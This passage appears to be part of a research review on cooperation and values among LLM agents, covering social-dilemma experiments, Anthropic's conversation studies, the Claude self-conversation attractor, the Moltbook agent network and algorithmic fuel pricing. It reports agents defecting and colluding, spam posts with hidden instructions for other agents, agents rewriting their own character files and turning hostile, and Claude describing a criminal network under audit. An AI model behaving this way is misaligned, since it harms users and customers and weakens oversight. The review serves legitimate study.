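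A group that relies on such habits has no margin for error. If five players contribute 20 each and the sixth contributes 18, the pool reaches only 118. At p = 0.9, each of the five can then expect to keep 2 units instead of 20. The sixth can expect to keep 2.2, so withholding 2 units reduces its expected return by nearly 18. Huynh and colleagues saw groups of mixed models fail this way when a single player held back in the last round.

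Instructions can also stop models from cooperating. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four kinds of social dilemma. When the models played a single round and could not make agreements, the recent ones defected almost every time. These included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's games. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated.

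The researchers then changed the rules and measured what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. With no changes, it was 7%. Letting players see what a new partner had done to others raised it to between 23% and 32%. Playing repeatedly with the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round each time, raised it to 59%. A mediator that players could appoint to choose for them raised it to 70%, and contracts to pay each other for particular choices raised it to 80%. In theory, each change allows selfish players to cooperate fully, so the differences reflect how well the models used them.

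Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switch to whichever models earn most. Without the new rules, this switching made outcomes even worse, but with repeated play, mediators or contracts, cooperation became nearly universal. The reasons the models gave for cooperating were mostly about their own gain. These results support Salib and Goldstein's case for enforceable contracts, but the software always enforced the contracts and no player was strong enough to ignore them.

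### Conventions without a leader

Groups of agents can also come to agree without any rules or leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each copy chose one letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five meetings, and its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

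Every group eventually settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Groups favored some letters over others even when individual agents had no preference at first, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed the bias. In one test with only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, statistically no different from chance. By the third meeting they picked it 56.3% of the time, and early successes with M then made it still more popular.

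Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 67% for Llama 2 to 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48. An attacker who controlled a few agents might therefore be able to change a convention among AIs.

These groups converged on an arbitrary choice. If many AIs agree about a value, they may likewise have picked it up from one another without any of them having a good reason for it. The experiment provides less evidence about cooperation that requires giving up a gain, because both players benefited from matching letters and neither had a reason to cheat. Each group also consisted of copies of one model, and the newest model tested dates from 2024.

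### Shared resources and successive generations

Models mostly failed to cooperate in early experiments that gave them a real temptation to act selfishly. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so the group can safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake. Most of the 15 models tested never kept a shared resource going for 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs, and in 33.3% when a selfish newcomer joined. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%.

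Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to poor foresight, which might improve with better models. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let eight newer models govern the fishery themselves. Agents wrote laws as short programs, previewed their effects and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of runs with lawmaking lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of runs without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, lawmaking raised the share only from zero to 2.5%.

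The agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but voted the proposal down. In a controlled test, the same expulsion law won 8% of votes when the preview named the victim and 55% when the expulsion was delayed and the preview showed no victim. Changing one sentence in the prompt raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. That gap is wider than the one Affonso found between the most and least cooperative models, so a ranking of models under one prompt may not hold if the wording changes.

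Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied how cooperation changes over generations of agents. Twelve agents took turns giving away part of their resources, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could benefit from its own generosity only through its reputation. After 12 rounds, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average and GPT-4o groups less so, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement.

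Small differences at the start may have had a large effect on whether a group succeeded. The first generation gave away between 50% and 54% on average in the three Claude groups that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes could not tell whether selection had made the Claude groups more generous or Claude tended to write more generous strategies each time it revised them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a condition without selection.

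Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then let successful strategies spread through simulated populations of 12. When the three types of strategy started in equal numbers, cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Cooperative strategies took over most often with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, in up to 70% of runs, whereas an earlier OpenAI model had come last in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. But Zúñiga Bolívar requested all three types, so the results show which strategies win, not which ones a model would choose. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones, so it may have looked cooperative partly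 because it wrote weak aggressive strategies.

Selfish strategies tend to spread in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three recent models write selfish and public-spirited strategies, then simulated 512 users who copied whoever earned more. When agents played in groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and everyone did badly. In one of the games, each contribution was doubled and split equally among the group, so a player in a group of n got back 2/n of what it paid in, which is half in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Players also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not identify and punish those who had not.

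Competition therefore pushed models towards cooperation in *CoopEval* but away from it in Willis and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models, but the larger difference was in the rules. Tewolde and colleagues let players recognise their partners or enforce agreements, while Willis and colleagues allowed neither.

### Familiar games and equal players

Language models have been trained on many of the thousands of explanations of the prisoner's dilemma in textbooks, lectures and blog posts. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is one reason their models did best at that game. Affonso hid the names of the options but kept the usual payoffs, which a model trained on these explanations could easily recognise. Such a model might be repeating what people have written about the game, and might act differently in a contract negotiation that nobody has labelled as a dilemma. Affonso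 planned to try other cover stories and goals but did not run those tests at scale.

The stakes were also tiny. A model doesn't keep or spend its points, so giving some up is a poor test of whether it would give up something that served its goals.

Most of these games also gave every player the same powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) identifies this as a gap in earlier experiments and introduces a game in which one agent can take everything left in a shared pool. This power is still limited, because a real AI that was more powerful than others might also be able to copy itself, deceive its overseers or stop people from switching it off. The last round of Affonso's games comes closer to this situation than most experiments, because the partner can no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro defected every time in that round, while Opus 4.6 often didn't, though it had only a few points to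 gain by defecting.

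## What deployed systems and groups of agents have done

Deployed models advise people, post on public websites and direct other models. Simpler software has set petrol prices for years. Nobody designed the payoffs in these settings, so a model is less likely to be repeating a textbook answer. But often only the company that runs a system has full records of what the system did.

### Values in ordinary conversations

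Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of February 2025. They removed the mainly factual ones, leaving 308,210 in which the reply called for some judgement. To protect privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and label the values in its replies. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape a reply. For example, if a user complained that her job did not match her role and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

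The labels included 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, or about 120. The common values are those of a good office worker, which is unsurprising given what people asked for. They are weak evidence of what Claude would do with power over its users.

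Helpfulness and transparency were among the values that varied least from task to task. Many others depended heavily on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical material. When Claude was supportive, it expressed one of the user's own values about a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether this was appropriate responsiveness or flattery. A few labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were alarming. Most of these appeared in roughly 30 conversations each (about 0.01%), and some were signs that users had bypassed the model's safeguards.

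Using Claude to judge Claude may have biased the results, since a model trained to be helpful may be more likely to identify helpfulness. Huang and colleagues also accept that conversations alone cannot fully reveal a model's underlying values.

A successor from July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, compares three newer models in 20 languages, using 309,815 conversations. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 and looked for ones that tend to appear together. This gave them four scales: deference to caution, warmth to rigour, depth to brevity, and candour to execution (producing a polished, confident result). They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

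The models differed slightly. On the first scale, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. All four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed.

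Claude's responses also varied by language, and were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore come away with different ideas of how good it was. Anthropic did not deliberately choose these differences and does not yet know what causes them. Some may be appropriate, since politeness differs between languages, but a developer who wants a model to have stable values would still want to know why they change with the language.

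Outsiders have had little chance to check such findings. Anthropic has let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, though it still decides who gets access. It believes this is the first arrangement of its kind.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

For its May 2025 system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model without a user, who would normally give a model something to do. It gave them little more than an invitation such as "You have complete freedom".

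In at least 90% of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most were discussing cosmic unity, with Sanskrit words, emoji and blank space. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before it turned spiritual. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and called the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state in which a process tends to end up from many different starting points.

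Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains it as a slight bias that grows because each copy builds on what the other has just written. Suppose that 2% of the opening message is spiritual and each reply increases that share by a tenth. After 30 replies it would be

2% × 1.1³⁰ ≈ 35%

The copies converged, but their agreement is poor evidence of good judgement because they had the same training and therefore the same biases. If they had shared a similar bias towards gardening, they would have converged on gardening instead. Neither introduced a new fact or a reason for the other to change its position.

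Claude could also reach this state after behaving badly. In automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude began by describing a criminal network with hidden servers and a way to disguise cryptocurrency payments. It finished with Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate, so someone who read only the ending would have judged its behaviour much too favourably.

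Later Claude models mostly end these conversations differently. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported 200 conversations between copies of each of several models. The spiritual ending occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually ended up exchanging single emoji. More than half of Mythos Preview's conversations ended with the copies coherently discussing why they could not stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has no section on such conversations.

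The spiritual ending also occurs in models other than Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had six models, each from a different developer, hold 60-message conversations with themselves, and several reached the blissful state.

After the conversations, Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the models dangerous requests, including some about chemistry and biology. The models responded safely more often than before, and most often after reaching the blissful state. This is a good effect, but refusing dangerous requests is only a small part of good judgement. In a separate questionnaire about human nature, knowledge and the world, eight models from six developers agreed on around half of the positions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues note that the models share training data and methods, so their agreement should not count as eight independent opinions.

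One model can also pull another towards its own habits. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and tracked how similar the replies were in wording and meaning. When each model debated a copy of itself, the different models' replies started out similar, then diverged as each model moved towards its own style. When two different models debated, Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

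One of Ko and Geiping's measures is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's own endings. They treat any score above one as a sign of separation, but the distance between the two sets already includes the spread within each. The score therefore can't fall below one, and two models with identical endings would score about two. The repeated runs that returned to similar places are better evidence. However strong the pull is, a model that wins over its partners this way doesn't necessarily have better values than they do.

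Models may also treat each other differently when they have work to do. Mythos Preview's conversations with itself could end in repeated thanks and farewells. But when the same model assigned work to subagents, the AI helpers it directs on a large job, Anthropic's staff sometimes found it "disrespectful". It gave curt orders, explained trivial things at length and left out context the helpers needed. It told one helper that speed mattered because it might die. Anthropic suspects that short commands are just more efficient. If so, courtesy between idle copies is a poor guide to how AIs would treat each other while working on a task.

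### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like website for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents start communities, write posts, comment and vote, and people are supposed only to watch. If Evans and colleagues are right that the next leap in intelligence will be social, Moltbook is a natural place to look for early signs of it.

Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that surrounds a language model with editable text files. The main ones are SOUL.md, which sets out the agent's character, MEMORY.md, which holds a compressed history, and HEARTBEAT.md, which wakes the agent on a schedule (Lewis, 2026, *Autoreflection*). The agent reads SOUL.md each time it wakes and can rewrite its files if it has permission.

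Some of what the agents wrote was very strange. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) mentions a lobster-themed religion, a manifesto and threads criticising the agents' human operators. One agent in Lewis's study titled a post "Every summary is a funeral". Others borrowed an idea from Islamic scholarship, which judges a saying of the Prophet partly by the chain of people who passed it on, to check whether a memory or a piece of software came from a trustworthy source.

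Posts like these made good news stories, but they are a badly biased sample. Lewis's data for the first 12 days contain 290,251 posts. If one post in 10,000 were astonishing by chance, reporters would have about 29 to quote.

Studies of the whole site give a better idea of what usually happened. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents, which had written more than four million posts and 19 million comments. As on human sites, a few agents and posts accounted for a large share of the activity and attention, and interest in a post faded with time. Attention may have been even more unequal than it is among people. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of upvotes.

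These patterns can arise without much of a society. If agents mostly vote for posts that already have votes, a few lucky posts will become enormously popular even if no agent has understood any of them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that, unless agents' social lives are very different from those of humans, their conversations may be a "thin simulacrum" of human ones, with little sustained exchange. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) finds that both coherence and reciprocity are weaker on Moltbook than on Reddit.

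*MoltNet* (2026), which follows 148,000 agents for a month, makes the best case that their behavior was social. After one of their posts earned many upvotes, agents posted more, and their writing moved away from the character they had declared. Communities developed their own conventions, and agents objected when others broke them, sometimes in communities other than their own. Early hostile posts made later replies in the same thread more hostile, but agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually stopped replying.

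That last finding is mildly encouraging, but agents can easily leave a quarrel on Moltbook. People provided the agents' computers and accounts, and an agent could not take another's computer by winning an argument. An agent that runs on a schedule may also drop a thread because its next session begins with something else. The agents' restraint is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if they were competing for something they needed.

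*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) attributes Moltbook's thin social life to the lack of a shared task. It notes that a study which found the site hollow also found that it became less so when the agents' instructions changed. Anthropic saw something similar in paired copies of its model, which sometimes invented a small project but dropped it within a few turns. If this explanation is right, Moltbook is a poor test of whether agents can cooperate, because it gave them little to cooperate on.

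### How much people steered the agents

People influenced Moltbook from the start by writing the agents' files, which can specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026), though some owners leave much more open than others. An agent may preach revolution because its owner told it to as a joke. People also got past the site's checks and ran large campaigns of spam and of posts with hidden instructions for other agents. The security company Wiz described Moltbook as a network "Any Human Can Control" in the title of a report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

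*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to use the timing of posts to separate human prompting from the agents' own activity. An agent that wakes every four hours might post at 12:05, 4:05 and 8:05. If it also posts at 5:17, someone may have told it to. Lewis similarly chose three agents whose timestamps and other traces, she argues, rule out the possibility that a human was directing them.

This method can detect a person who dictates individual posts, but it can't show who chose the agent's character. An owner could write "you are a prophet of the lobster god" in SOUL.md and then leave the agent alone for a month. The agent would post at regular times even though the religion was the owner's idea.

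Researchers disagree about how much agents changed one another's behaviour. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reports an earlier finding that agents' behaviour depended mainly on their SOUL.md files and hardly at all on social feedback. *MoltNet* found that agents drifted from their declared characters, and more so the more they interacted. Both findings could be right if the file determines most of what an agent does and feedback such as upvotes gradually changes the rest. An agent that can edit its own SOUL.md might also make a temporary change permanent, and in documented cases agents' personalities drifted or turned hostile after they edited the file.

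The drift gives little reassurance that AIs will come to share good values. The agents moved towards whatever earned upvotes, much as a reward-seeking model moves towards whatever its grader scores highly. They might have moved just as readily towards something harmful if it had been popular.

### Fuel prices in Germany

Unlike Moltbook's agents, petrol stations had a great deal to gain from working together. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017. This software is much older and simpler than today's AI agents, but its decisions involved real money.

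Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available. Comparing adopters with other stations could still be misleading, because a station might buy the software when its local market was already changing. They therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since headquarters is less likely to be reacting to conditions in one station's local market.

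The 2020 version of Assad and colleagues' study found that margins, the difference between price and cost, rose only at stations that had competitors. This suggests the software did more than help each station run its business better, because that should have raised margins at stations without rivals too. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. They rose by 28% when both did, according to an earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, that increase would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

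A rival that reacts quickly makes price cuts less attractive. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €10 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and doubles its sales, it earns €16 an hour until the other matches the cut. Each then sells 100 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents and earns €8. If the rival takes eight hours to react, the first station gains €48, which it takes another 24 hours to lose. If the rival uses software that reacts in six minutes, the first station gains 60 cents and loses it within the next 18 minutes. After that, both stations would have earned more by keeping the original price, but their customers would have paid more.

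Pricing programs can keep prices high without contact between managers at competing firms and without any concept of a cartel, because high prices are one of several equilibria that patient players can sustain. Assad and colleagues observed prices but not the software's reasoning, so their study does not prove that the programs learned to punish price cuts. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say more cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition".

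The two programs cooperated very well in terms of the stations' profits, but at drivers' expense. The station owners could have switched the software off, but they had little reason to while it was raising their margins, so human control did not protect customers.
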